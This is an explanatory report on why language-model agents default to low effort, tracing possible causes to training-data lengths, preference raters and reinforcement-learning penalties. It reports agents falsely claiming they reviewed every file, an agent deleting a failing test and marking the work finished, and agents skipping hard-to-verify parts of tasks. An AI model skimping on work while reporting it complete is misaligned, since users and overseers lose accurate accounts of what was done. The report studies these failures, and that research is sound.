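# Why language-model agents default to low effort: explanations from training

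## What an effort-minimising default is, and where training could produce one

A language-model agent is a language model that calls tools, such as a file reader or a terminal, in a loop that continues until the model ends it. Such agents often do less than the user asked for. In July 2026 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave *Fortune* an example (Nolan, *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, 2026). A user had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to go through each of 80 files, flag the problems and fix what it could. The agent supplied a full report and said it had finished all 80 files, but it had opened only 11.

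An effort-minimising default is an agent's tendency to do less than a task needs, although it could do more and nobody has told it to save effort. The term is more neutral than "laziness", which users have called this behaviour since at least 2023, when they complained about ChatGPT. "Laziness" suggests a motive, and nobody has shown one. Most of the proposed explanations involve training: the lengths of the texts a model learned from, the preferences of the people who rated its answers, limits and penalties on long attempts, and rewards based only on the surface of the work. Another possible cause is the effort setting, which a company applies after training, when it builds the model into a product.

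### A working test

Skimped work counts as an instance of the default if:

1. the agent did less than the task needed;
2. nobody had told it to economise, neither the user nor the company's own standing instructions;
3. the same model does the fuller work when the user asks again, or at a higher effort setting (a control for how much a model reasons and does before it finishes).

Russell's case meets the first condition, since the user asked for each file. It may not meet the second, because the product's standing instructions could have told the agent to save effort, though no such instruction appears in the story. The third is untested, since nobody reports sending the agent back to the other 69 files. The case is probably an instance of an effort-minimising default, but the anecdote alone can't establish that.

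Several published definitions use only the first condition, so they don't separate low effort from inability. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a scheme for sorting agent failures, flags "premature termination" whenever $\neg\,\mathrm{goalMet}(output_{last}, endReq(H))$ holds, meaning that the agent's last output falls short of the end conditions set in the conversation $H$. This covers both an agent that gave up early and one that had no idea how to go on. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long patient-advocacy cases, and 71% of its 1,053 incomplete runs ended with the agent calling the "finish" command while required work was still open. The main reason given in the paper is that the agents did not work out how to reach the required outcomes, so much of this early finishing may be due to inability.

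The same problem appears in single answers. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) called an answer "lazy" if it was much shorter than requested and missed at least one explicit requirement. Every condition in the experiment met that definition. But when the prompt pressed for detail, a DeepSeek model that had stopped at about 130 words wrote 712 of the 1,000 requested, so it could evidently do more than it did by default. In one of the OpenAI comparisons, the two answers were 269 and 299 words long, so pressing for detail hardly helped. It is unclear from these results whether that model lacked the ability to write more or ignored the instruction.

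One retry proves little, because the same prompt produces different runs. The test needs rates over many runs. The best available rates come from Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), who in effect ran Russell's anecdote as an experiment in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave twelve models five review jobs, each covering 100 to 519 files, and repeated each job 20 times per model. They counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to it reached the model through a tool. Even on that generous count, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

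The size of the models' context windows, the amount of text they can take in at once, does not explain this. The largest of the five jobs filled 76% of the smallest window among the commercial models, and the others filled 27% or less. Reduced effort settings don't explain it either, because the commercial agents ran at "high", the default tier in each of their products.

Comparing what an agent covers by default with what it covers when the request pushes it can show whether it was able to do the fuller work. Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models 600 more times with an instruction to do everything alone, and 600 times with an instruction to hand parts of the job to subagents (other instances of the model that the main agent starts and directs). Average coverage rose from 86.9% of files with the first instruction to 97.3% with the second, which recovered 10.4 of the 13.1 percentage points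 missing from full coverage. The share of planted defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%.

This is good evidence that the models could read more, but it doesn't test effort alone, because each subagent starts with an empty context window and a model may work better on a few files than on many. Comparing the "do everything alone" runs with the original ones gives a cleaner hint. Claude Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models never used subagents in the original runs, so the only new part of the instruction for them was to do all the work themselves. These four models touched every file in 120 of 400 attempts in the original runs and in 189 of 400 with the added sentence. Opus 5 alone went from 39 in 100 to 72. The experiment wasn't designed for this comparison, so the result deserves limited weight. Still, if one sentence about doing all the work changes the rate that much, a good part of the gap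 was not due to a lack of ability.

### Thrift and false reports

Reading 11 files out of 80 can be enough. If the user wants to know where a program sets a certain variable, the agent can search all 80 files and read the 11 that match. Opening the rest would waste the user's money. How much the agent should read depends on the request, and Russell's user had asked for every file.

Falsely reporting that work is complete is a separate behaviour from skipping it, although the two often occur together. In the incomplete runs of Smyth and colleagues, 52.8% of the final responses explicitly claimed a complete review, and another 27.5% didn't mention the gap. The remaining 19.6% admitted it, which shows that an agent can do too little and still be honest about it. An agent can also work hard, fail, and hide the failure. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found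 severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In one of them, the agent tried to convert a set of tests, deleted one that it could not get to pass, and marked the conversion as finished.

Low effort and misleading reporting also respond differently to the same intervention. When Smyth's team required subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, but the share of those reviews that misled the reader rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Agents read more files but were no more candid about the ones they still skipped. An explanation of one behaviour therefore need not explain the other, and several proposed causes of low effort, such as a limit on length, have no obvious connection to lying.

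Ryan Greenblatt describes months of such failures in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. When Greenblatt asked models "did you complete the full instructions?", they typically answered no immediately. This suggests that the models had the information, at least once asked. Greenblatt also grants that in many of the examples it is unclear how much is misalignment and how much is limited capability.

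### The forms it takes

Unread files are the easiest form to count, since the transcript records every read. In programming, this includes edits to code that the agent never opened. Skipped checks are a similar form, where the agent writes code but does not run it. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), which has agents write whole code repositories, found that reasoning models declared the job done too soon. It hypothesises that the models become confident in their code by reasoning about it, and rely on that reasoning instead of testing. Another form is the simplest fix, where the agent patches a symptom when the task called for repairing the underlying problem. An AMD director who audited nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions complained of a preference for the easiest or fastest action over the best one.

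Early stopping means ending a run before the task is done, although budget remains. Anthropic's definition of agentic "laziness" includes early stopping, incomplete answers and cut corners. Redwood Research reports that agents tend to leave out the tricky parts of a task, where failure would be visible and completion is hard to check with a program. If agents were only saving effort, we would expect them to leave out the longest parts first.

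The last form is asking for permission needlessly. Anthropic reports that people who tried Claude Opus 4.8 before its release complained of "early stopping", in which the model often asked unnecessary follow-up questions or told the user to go to bed. But the same users also complained about deleted files, and a question before a deletion is worth the interruption.

Users complain about some other agent failures more often than about low effort. Of the user reports of failed delegation that *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted into types, 4.5% concerned agents that stopped too soon, 15.4% agents that kept running without getting anywhere, and 9.1% agents that wasted resources. These are shares of complaints, so they are weak evidence of how often each failure happens. Users easily notice an agent stuck in a loop, but they won't know that an agent left 69 files unopened until they check.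 Still, any explanation of why agents do too little has to be consistent with the fact that they also often do too much.

### Why counting tokens does not measure it

Models read and write text in tokens, pieces of about a word or less. The number of tokens in a run is an unreliable gauge of effort, because a run can be long for reasons unrelated to what the task needs. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) tested every distinct version of the code that five models produced while fixing software bugs, to find the step at which each run first had a correct fix. In 38–82% of successful runs, the agent's first edit to the source code was already a correct fix, but the agents kept working. In Qwen3-Coder's successful runs, a median of 35–37% of all steps came after the correct fix, and for Laguna-XS.2 the figure was 54–60%.

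Most of those extra steps went into checking the work and exploring the code. An agent has no confirmation that its first patch is right, so some of this is the diligence that users find missing elsewhere. But in 1–8% of cases the agent replaced its correct patch with a wrong one. A shorter run would have been better in those cases, even though, measured by token count, it would have counted as lower effort.

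Cut-offs in steps have the same weakness. *NL2Repo-Bench* defines early termination as calling "finish" within fewer than 100 turns, which makes sense for building a whole repository but not for correcting a typo. Counting files can also overstate an agent's effort. In 17.8% of the runs where Smyth's agents touched every file, they read less than half of the lines.

A better measure compares what the agent did with what the task required. Before any agent ran, Smyth and colleagues listed the lines of each file that a reviewer would have to see to find each planted defect. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all of those lines, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Such a list takes work to build, and few of the experiments on training have one. Most report only length and accuracy, so each must separately argue that shorter output means the agent did too little.

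### How an agent is made

Developers build an agent in stages, and each proposed cause enters at a particular one.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, and so also learns how long different kinds of text usually run (its output-length prior). If very long outputs are rare in that text, the model may tend to end its outputs early whatever the task.

Next, during fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers that people or other models have written to sample requests. It also imitates where those answers stop, so a collection of short answers can further narrow the range of lengths it usually writes.

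The next stage is learning from human preferences, in which raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer, and then adjusts the first model so that its answers score well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 mentions feedback from both humans and AI, with crowd workers supplying preferences. If raters prefer short answers, the model will learn to give them. It is doubtful that they do, since Aditya Singhal, who works on agents at Amazon, told Nolan that raters favoured longer answers and that developers then pushed the other way to hold down costs.

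Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is the stage that most resembles an agent's eventual work. The model makes a complete attempt at a task, called a rollout, from the prompt to its last token or action. A grader, often a program that runs tests, turns the outcome into a number, the reward. Training then makes the choices in high-scoring rollouts more likely. Three of the proposed causes belong here:

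- The episode horizon, the most steps or tokens a rollout may use before the system cuts it off. If long attempts fail because they hit the limit, the model may learn to finish early.
- A length penalty, which subtracts from the reward as rollouts get longer. Applied to an agent's whole run, in tokens, turns or tool calls, it is a token-cost penalty.
- A grader that checks only the surface. If 11 files and a confident summary earn as much as 80 files, nothing in the reward favours the other 69.

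In the third case, developers often give one reward for the whole rollout, as Smyth and colleagues point out, so skipping a step in a successful run gets the same credit as the steps that led to the success.

Finally, the company deploys the model inside a harness, the software that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. The model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) no longer change, but its behaviour can still change a good deal. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* describes a score as a function of the model, settings, harness and scoring, and a change in any of the four can change the result. One of the settings is effort. Claude Fable 5 has five effort levels, from "low" to "max", according to *Behold Mythos!*, and with Opus 4.8 Anthropic let claude.ai users control how much effort the model puts into a task. A product that ships with a low level selected will produce skimped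 work even if training left the model diligent.

### What it takes to show a cause

A clean experiment changes one training stage and holds the others fixed. An experimenter could make two copies of a fine-tuned model and train both on the same tasks, with the same grader, horizon and number of updates, but add a length penalty to only one copy's reward. The experimenter would then run both copies in the same harness at the same effort setting, give each the 80 files a few dozen times, and count the files each opens. The difference between the counts estimates that penalty's effect on that model.

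One experiment would not settle the matter for every model, because the causes can depend on one another. If the grader catches every skipped file, skipping loses the reward, and a mild length penalty should mostly trim waste. But the same penalty makes skipping files the easiest way to score well if the grader reads only the final summary. An experiment could therefore show that the length penalty causes low effort with a lax grader but not with a strict one.

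Comparing two released models gives much weaker evidence. Redwood Research found early stopping less severe in Claude Opus 4.6 than in Opus 4.5, which often finished just before it ran out of context. That is consistent with models learning to wrap up before a limit. But the context window grew from 200,000 tokens to a million between the two versions, and Anthropic presumably changed much else in training that outsiders cannot see.

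The harness can also cause behaviour that seems to come from the model. In the original runs of Smyth's experiment, Opus 5 never used subagents, while Sonnet 5 used them in 61 runs out of 100. Smyth's team cite a user's bug report that traces this difference to a line in Claude Code's standing instructions, added only for Opus 5, against calling subagents unless the user asks for them. In another case, Anthropic found that a fault in how Claude Code handled context had been discarding the model's earlier reasoning, which users had seen as forgetfulness and odd choices of tools. Anthropic's alignment tests for Opus 4.8 would not necessarily catch such problems, because they focus on the model itself and do not cover behaviour caused by changes to the apps around it.

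For the commercial models that people complain about, only the developers can run the clean experiment, and they publish little about their rewards. The Haiku 4.5 card's account of training names the broad techniques and describes one specific measure, training the model to know how much of its context window it had used, but it gives no reward formula. When Anthropic asked another of its models to check the alignment section of the Opus 4.8 card for omissions, it excluded competitively sensitive information that it did not want to disclose. In November 2026, thezvi covered the newest card's training summary in one line of *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, noting no meaningful differences from earlier cards.

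Much of the evidence is therefore indirect. Researchers can rerun parts of the training on open models, but these are usually smaller than the commercial ones and work on narrower tasks. Evidence about the commercial models comes from companies' occasional remarks, the behaviour of the finished product, and informed guesses. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, told Nolan that developers train models to solve problems without too much compute, "for obvious economic reasons". This is plausible, but Bengio was giving an outside view and did not identify a particular penalty in any particular model. Greenblatt also suspects that training rewards finishing early or makes continuing risky, perhaps through a length penalty or truncation. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards the appearance of completion and that a short episode horizon may make this worse, but they leave testing that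 pressure to others.

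## Length habits learned from training data: GPT-4 in 2023–24 and the LongWriter experiment

A model can learn to write short answers before any reward-based training, because pretraining and fine-tuning both teach it how long texts usually are. This explanation became popular in late 2023, when users of OpenAI's GPT-4 complained that it no longer finished its work. The best-known test from that episode was weak, but researchers produced much stronger evidence in 2024 by changing the lengths of a model's fine-tuning examples and measuring how its answers changed.

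### The complaints about GPT-4

According to BestHub's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, reports of shorter, less detailed code date from OpenAI's developer event on 6 November 2023. Developers complained that GPT-4 wrote incomplete programs, often with a comment such as "…add logic here…" in place of code. Other users had the same problem outside programming. The day after Thanksgiving, ChatGPT told one user to fill in the remaining data themselves (Science Times, 2023).

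OpenAI replied in early December that it had not updated the model since 11 November, that the change wasn't intentional, and that it was looking into a fix. The company added in another post that month that separate training runs on the same data can produce models with noticeably different writing styles and refusal behaviour. Nagpaul (2024), in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*, attributes this post to OpenAI's chief executive. Such variation could explain why a new version of GPT-4 unintentionally did less than an old one, but not why one fixed version would get worse between mid-November and December. If the weights stayed the same, either more users were noticing an old problem or something in the model's input had changed.

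On 25 January 2024 OpenAI released an updated GPT-4 Turbo, which its *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) describes as more thorough at tasks like code generation and "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'". As The Decoder noted, OpenAI gave no details of what it had fixed. Ten days later Altman wrote that ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy". These statements left it unclear whether the cause was the training data, the rewards or something else. Nagpaul also describes the opposite complaint, from Reddit users who asked for a short summary and received an essay.

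### The winter-break hypothesis

Products often insert the current date into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message, so the model's input changes every day even when its weights don't. In December 2023 a ChatGPT user, Mike Swoopskee, suggested that GPT-4 might have learned from its training data that people slow down in December and leave bigger projects for the new year. If so, the model would write less whenever its prompt contained a December date.

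The developer Rob Lynch tested the idea on GPT-4 Turbo. Lynch wrote two system prompts, one dated May and the other December, and sent each with the same request to implement a machine-learning task in code without libraries. The 477 completions for each month averaged 4,298 characters with the May date and 4,086 with the December date. A t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, gave a p-value below $2.28 \times 10^{-7}$. The programmer Simon Willison quoted Lynch's post and its figures on a blog.

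Ian Arawjo, an AI researcher, then reported that the result "still" did not reproduce at N=240, which implies at least one earlier failed attempt. Arawjo also objected that the t-test was invalid because the lengths did not follow a normal distribution. This objection seems weaker than the failed replication, because the average length of 477 completions is almost normally distributed even when individual lengths aren't, unless a few extreme outputs dominate. Lynch's numbers imply that the lengths had a standard deviation of roughly 630 characters. If the difference was real and Arawjo had 240 completions for each month, the replication should have had about a 95% chance of detecting it. If 240 was the total, the chance falls to about 75%.

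Even if Lynch's difference was real, it would be poor evidence for a winter habit, because any two dates might produce a difference. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, gave six open models the same questions under pairs of ordinary dates from 2024 to 2026, with everything else fixed. Depending on the model, the text of 38–81% of the final answers changed, and their length changed by an average of 5–27%. Lynch's difference was 5%. Such changes could cancel out over many different requests, but Lynch used a single request.

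*Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models under every date of 2024. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions differed by up to 6 percentage points between a model's best and worst dates, but showed no trend over the year (the median correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02). A given date moved two models' scores in the same direction 51% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. If these models had all learned a December slump from similar text, their scores should have dropped together in December. The comparison is imperfect because the study measured accuracy rather than length and did not include GPT-4 Turbo.

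A fair test of the hypothesis would use dates from every month of several years and many unrelated tasks, and would count missing work instead of characters. Even that would only show that a December date changes a finished model's answers. To attribute the change to pretraining, someone would also have to show that text written in December is shorter or less complete, and ideally train a second model on the same text with the dates shuffled. An explanation based on what people do in winter is easy to invent after the fact. If the May answers had been the short ones, someone could have pointed to spring holidays. The effect is also too small to explain the complaints, because users were reporting that GPT-4 left out whole functions, not that its answers were 5% shorter.

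### Aider's count of missing code

*Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, published by the terminal programming tool Aider, measured the omissions directly. Aider's existing benchmark of 133 small exercises revealed few of them, because GPT-4 Turbo typically skipped code on only the two or three exercises with the most code. The new benchmark had 89 harder tasks drawn from nine popular Python projects. In each, the model had to move one method out of a large class and make it a stand-alone function, which is mostly copying and takes little reasoning. A script then checked that the new function had about as many syntactic elements as the old method, to catch cases where the model had replaced the body with a comment.

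GPT-4 Turbo passed 20% of the tasks with Aider's usual format, in which the model writes a block of code to find and a block to replace it. It left placeholder comments in 12 tasks. When Aider asked for the edits as unified diffs, a standard format for recording code changes, the score rose to 61% and the number of tasks with placeholders fell to 4. The previous model, from June 2023, went from 26% to 59% with the same switch, even though 28% of the files were too large for its context window.

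The scores are a rough measure of effort. GPT-4 Turbo failed about 71 tasks in the original format, and at most 12 of those failures included a placeholder comment. Many of the others may have been botched edits, which the script also marked as failures. The placeholder count is a better measure of effort, though its drop from 12 to 4 is based on only 89 tasks.

Even so, GPT-4 Turbo could evidently write much of the code it was leaving out, since the weights were identical in both conditions. Aider's explanation is that a diff is text for a program to read, and a program can't follow an instruction like "include original method body" as a person can. That fits a habit learned from training data. Programmers who answer questions online often abbreviate code for human readers, and a model trained on their answers would do the same in that kind of text. The explanation is a guess, and Aider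 did not test it separately from the other advantages of diffs. Prompts claiming that the user was blind, had no hands and would tip $2,000 lowered the scores in both formats.

Aider also tested the January model, which OpenAI had built to be more thorough. According to Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version*, it did worse than the November model when asked for code as diffs, but better when asked for the older format. The improvement therefore depended on the format the user requested.

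### What LongWriter changed

Unlike these tests, *LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) investigated the training data. Models of the time could read over 100,000 tokens but seemed unable to write much more than 2,000 words. The researchers asked eight models for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words, such as a 10,000-word article on the history of the Roman Empire, and none wrote more than around 2,000. They checked that no output had hit a token limit.

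LongWriter tested the hypothesis that "one can only speak as long as one has read", meaning that a model's answers can only be as long as those in its fine-tuning data. The researchers started with GLM-4-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters that had not yet been trained to chat, and 180,000 examples of requests with answers. They made three versions of this dataset, each with a different limit on answer length, trained a copy of the model on each, and asked the copies for texts of 500 to 4,000 words.

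| Longest answer kept in the data | Share of examples kept | Longest outputs after training |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The training sets in the last two rows differ by only 1.9% of the examples, or about 3,400 answers, yet the longest outputs doubled. Fine-tuning had limited how much the model would write. The amount of data can't explain the doubling, and neither can pretraining, since all three copies came from the same pretrained model, which had already seen far longer documents.

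The researchers then tried to increase the models' output length by adding longer examples to the training data. No existing model would write such long texts in one go, so they had GPT-4o plan each text as a list of paragraphs and write them one at a time, with the earlier paragraphs included in the prompt. This produced 6,000 examples of 2,000 to 32,000 words. After training on these and the original 180,000 examples, the models' longest outputs were between 10,000 and 20,000 words. For requests of 4,000 words or more, GLM-4-9B's score for matching the requested length rose from 0 to 80.3 out of 100 (a score of 0 means that the text was less than a third of the requested length). For requests under 500 words, the score barely changed, from 83.8 to 83.9, so the model had not simply become wordier. GPT-4o also rated the quality of the outputs higher than before.

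One result in the paper doesn't fit its slogan. The researchers also trained a model on 6,000 long texts from pretraining data, paired with requests that a model had written afterwards to match them. These texts were also 2,000 to 32,000 words long, but the model trained on them still scored 0 on the longest requests. Bai and colleagues blame messy web text and requests unlike those that real users make. Long examples are therefore not enough. They also have to be good and follow the kind of request that should get a long answer. This makes the first experiment a little harder to interpret, because deleting the long answers also deleted the requests for them. The copies trained on shorter answers may have lacked practice in obeying such requests as much as practice in writing at length.

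GPT-4 Turbo had an unusually low length limit in these tests. It scored 12.3 for length on requests for 2,000 to 4,000 words and 0 on longer ones, while the later GPT-4o scored 65.5 on the 2,000 to 4,000 word requests. This is consistent with short fine-tuning examples having shaped GPT-4's behaviour in 2023, but OpenAI has not published the data, and other parts of training, such as raters' preferences, also affect length. A limit near 2,000 words also wouldn't explain Aider's placeholders, since the methods in that benchmark were much shorter. A habit of abbreviating code would be a better explanation, but LongWriter didn't test for one.

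### How a model learns when to stop

A language model has no separate module that decides when it has written enough. Each training example ends with a special end-of-text token, often abbreviated EOS, and the model learns to predict it the way it learns to predict any other token. For an answer of $n$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to a request $x$, training minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;-\; \log p(\mathrm{EOS} \mid x, y_{\le n}).$$

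The last term raises the probability of stopping where the example stopped. The other terms lower it at each earlier position, because the correct token there was a word and the probabilities at each position add up to one.

When the model writes, it draws a token at each position, and the text ends as soon as it draws the end token. Write $h_t$ for the probability of drawing it at position $t$, given that the text has got that far. The chance that the end token arrives at exactly position $n$ is then

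$$P(T = n) = h_n \prod_{t=1}^{n-1} (1 - h_t).$$

If $h_t$ were always 0.001, texts would average 1,000 tokens. In a real model it varies with the request and with what the text has covered so far, so the same model can answer a factual question in a sentence and still write an essay. The fine-tuning data contain no examples of continuing past the length of the longest text, so beyond that length the model has to extrapolate.

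Older experiments suggest that learning when to stop extrapolates badly to longer sequences. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020), researchers trained pairs of networks on three tasks. The two networks in each pair were identical except that only one learned to predict the end token. At test time, both were forced to continue to the correct length, so neither could stop early. The networks that had learned to predict the end token still did worse on sequences longer than those in training. Their internal states tracked how much they had already produced, in a way that broke down beyond the lengths seen in training. According to the summary in *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a network trained without the end token on strings of nested brackets could handle strings up to ten times longer than any it had seen.

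The bias can also make outputs too long. *The Devil is in the EOS* cites work on machine translation in which models gave too much probability to short outputs and stopped early, but also work on image captioning in which models trained on long captions kept writing after they had described everything. Models copy the lengths in their training data, so the bias produces low effort only if those lengths are too short for the task.

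### From the length of an answer to the length of a run

None of this evidence comes from agents. An agent that reviews 80 files writes dozens of short messages, each ending in a call to a file reader, and none of them needs to be close to 2,000 words long. To make their long examples, Bai and colleagues used a program that repeatedly prompted GPT-4o for the next paragraph. The model produced about 20,000 words this way, though it stopped at about 2,000 in a single answer, so the limit applied to each output and not to the total. A prior over the length of one answer could therefore explain a thin final report, or a large edit with placeholders in it, but it is a poor explanation for why an agent quits after opening 11 files.

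But an agent makes a similar decision at a larger scale. After each tool result, the model either calls another tool or ends the run by writing a closing message. Suppose an agent has 80 files to work through and a fixed 5% chance of stopping after each one. Half of its runs would be over by the 14th file, and fewer than 2 in 100 would get through all 80. Even a 1% chance would end more than half of the runs early, although real agents don't stop at random like this. If a model learns this probability from examples, the relevant feature is the number of steps in demonstrations of whole agent runs.

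*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) comes closest to a LongWriter experiment for agents. The researchers fine-tuned four versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on recorded runs in which a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, had completed tasks in a terminal. All four versions used the same runs, cut to about the first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. Each version then made eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs.

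The number of successful attempts rose from 78 with the shortest cut-off to 97, then 111, and levelled off at 110 with the longest. Dang and colleagues conclude that short demonstrations make agents stop too early and long ones make them persist when they shouldn't. Most of the gain came from runs in which the agent recovered after something went wrong. These successes numbered 61 with the shortest cut-off and 82 with the 12,000-token one.

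This supports the general idea that agents trained on short demonstrations give up, but the experiment differs from LongWriter. Bai and colleagues removed long examples entirely, while Dang and colleagues cut them off. A run cut at 4,000 tokens loses its ending, so the only endings left in the data belong to short jobs. It also loses the later stages, where the stronger model dealt with failed commands and checked its results. The agent may then stop early because it learned that runs are short, or because it never learned what to do once its first approach fails, which is closer to inability than to low effort. In their theoretical account, Dang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, since they treat the problem as missing supervision of the later decisions.

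The lengths of the resulting runs don't settle the question either. If agents simply copied the length of their demonstrations, successful runs should have got longer as the cut-off rose. But the shortest successful runs came from the 12,000-token version, which averaged 10.8 rounds of interaction, compared with 12.7 for the 16,000-token version. Successful runs are also a biased sample, because an agent that quits too soon usually fails, and its run is then left out of the average.

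As in LongWriter, the choice of long examples mattered as well as their length. When the researchers trained first on short openings and then only on the continuations to which the model already assigned the highest probability, successes at 16,000 tokens rose from 110 to 126. Using half of the long data produced 122 successes.

### Whether reinforcement learning overrides the habit

Commercial agents go through reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, which could in principle erase any length habits they had learned from it. In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) show that a reward can teach a model to write long outputs without any long fine-tuning examples. They started from Qwen2.5-32B before any fine-tuning on answers and trained it with GRPO, an algorithm that scores several attempts at one prompt against each other. A third of the training signal came from a length reward.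 Another model estimated how long a good answer should be, for example 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. An answer inside that range earned 1, and a shorter one earned its length divided by the lower limit, so 1,350 words earned 0.5. Both the length score and the writing-quality score rose steadily over training.

Before reinforcement learning, the final version was also trained on an extra 30 billion tokens of books, reports and papers. It started reinforcement learning with better length scores and finished with higher rewards overall. This may mean that pretraining on long text helps, though the extra training data also included some examples in the right output format.

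Wu and colleagues rewarded their model for length, while an agent's developers usually reward it for finishing a task. A length penalty, like the one researchers tried on Qwen3-4B in 2026, would instead favor shorter output. Wu and colleagues' model had also skipped fine-tuning, so it had no learned limit to overcome. Bai and colleagues later applied preference training to one of their fine-tuned models, which raised its length score on the longest requests from 80.3 to 90.3. But that model had already seen thousands of long examples, and the preference data again rewarded it for matching the requested length. The missing experiment would start with a model fine-tuned on short runs and then reward it only for correct work.

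The short habit may survive this, because reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that already turns up in the model's attempts. Suppose the agent with a 5% chance of stopping after each file is trained with GRPO, which compares 16 attempts at a time, and a strict grader gives 1 for a complete review and 0 for anything less. About three quarters of the groups will contain no complete review, so every attempt in them will score 0. GRPO learns only from differences within a group, so these groups will contribute nothing. The remaining groups would slowly push the agent towards longer runs if training lasts long enough. Giving credit for each file read properly would speed this up a great deal, because an attempt that covered 30 files would then score higher than one that covered 11.

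## Whether human raters reward brevity: length bias in preference data

Length habits could also come from the people who rate a model's answers. The hypothesis is that raters prefer the shorter of two answers, the reward model learns to score short answers highly, and an agent trained on those scores generalises from writing less to doing less. Most published data contradict the first two steps, since people usually pick the longer answer in ordinary chat. A less direct version holds up better, in which raters made models wordy and developers then pushed too hard for brevity.

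### How choices become a reward

A rater sees a request $x$ with two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and picks one. Most reward models turn such choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a score $R(x,y)$ and assumes that

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)}+e^{R(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

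Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher wins 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the language model on these scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

The formula doesn't distinguish between reasons for a choice. If the chosen answers tend to be long, the reward model may simply learn that length is good. To estimate how much length contributes, researchers can add a term for it. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) splits the reward into a quality part $q$ and a part proportional to length, which gives

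$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(q_1 - q_2 + \rho\,[\mathrm{len}(y_1)-\mathrm{len}(y_2)]\big).$$

The brevity hypothesis needs $\rho$ to be negative.

Suppose raters compare many answers from two models, A and B. A wins 65% of the time when its answer is 100 words longer than B's, and 45% of the time when its answer is 100 words shorter. In log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, these are 0.62 and −0.20. A's lead in quality is the same in both cases, but the effect of length changes sign. So half the sum, 0.21, is A's lead in quality, and half the difference, 0.41, is the effect of 100 extra words. At equal length, A would win 55% of the time. A reward model that learned these choices would give about twice as much reward for 100 extra words as for everything else that makes A better than B.

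### What raters choose

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides one of the more carefully controlled estimates of length bias. It reanalyses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 models on a scale of 1 to 100. Each person rated up to four answers to the same prompt. The analysis compares answers to the same prompt and adjusts for model, screen position and eleven other text features. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, the largest effect of any feature. When both answers came from the same model, the difference was still 1.84 points.

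This preference is real but not overwhelming, since the best and worst answers to a prompt were typically 52 points apart. The answers were also short, with a median of 57 words, so a preference for 90 words over 60 may not extend to 900 over 600.

The participants' written comments also suggest a preference for longer answers. Text-matching rules found at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of participants and at least one request for longer answers from 24%. Both shares are too low because the rules missed most requests of both kinds. People who asked for shorter answers put less weight on length when rating, but the study estimates that the preference for length would roughly disappear only in someone who had asked for shorter answers in every other conversation.

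Larger differences in length have larger effects. Users of Scale AI's chat application compare pairs of answers during their own conversations. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports that an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival wins 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer wins 67% of the time. Some of this gap must reflect quality, because an answer 2,000 tokens shorter may have left out half of what the user wanted. But the preference for length remained when Scale AI controlled for each model's strength, formatting and loading time. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* also reports a positive coefficient for answer length (0.2381) on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous models.

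A few datasets show little or no bias towards longer answers. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found no discernible difference in average length between the answers people preferred and those they rejected. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest bias towards length, in data where most pairs were nearly equal in length.

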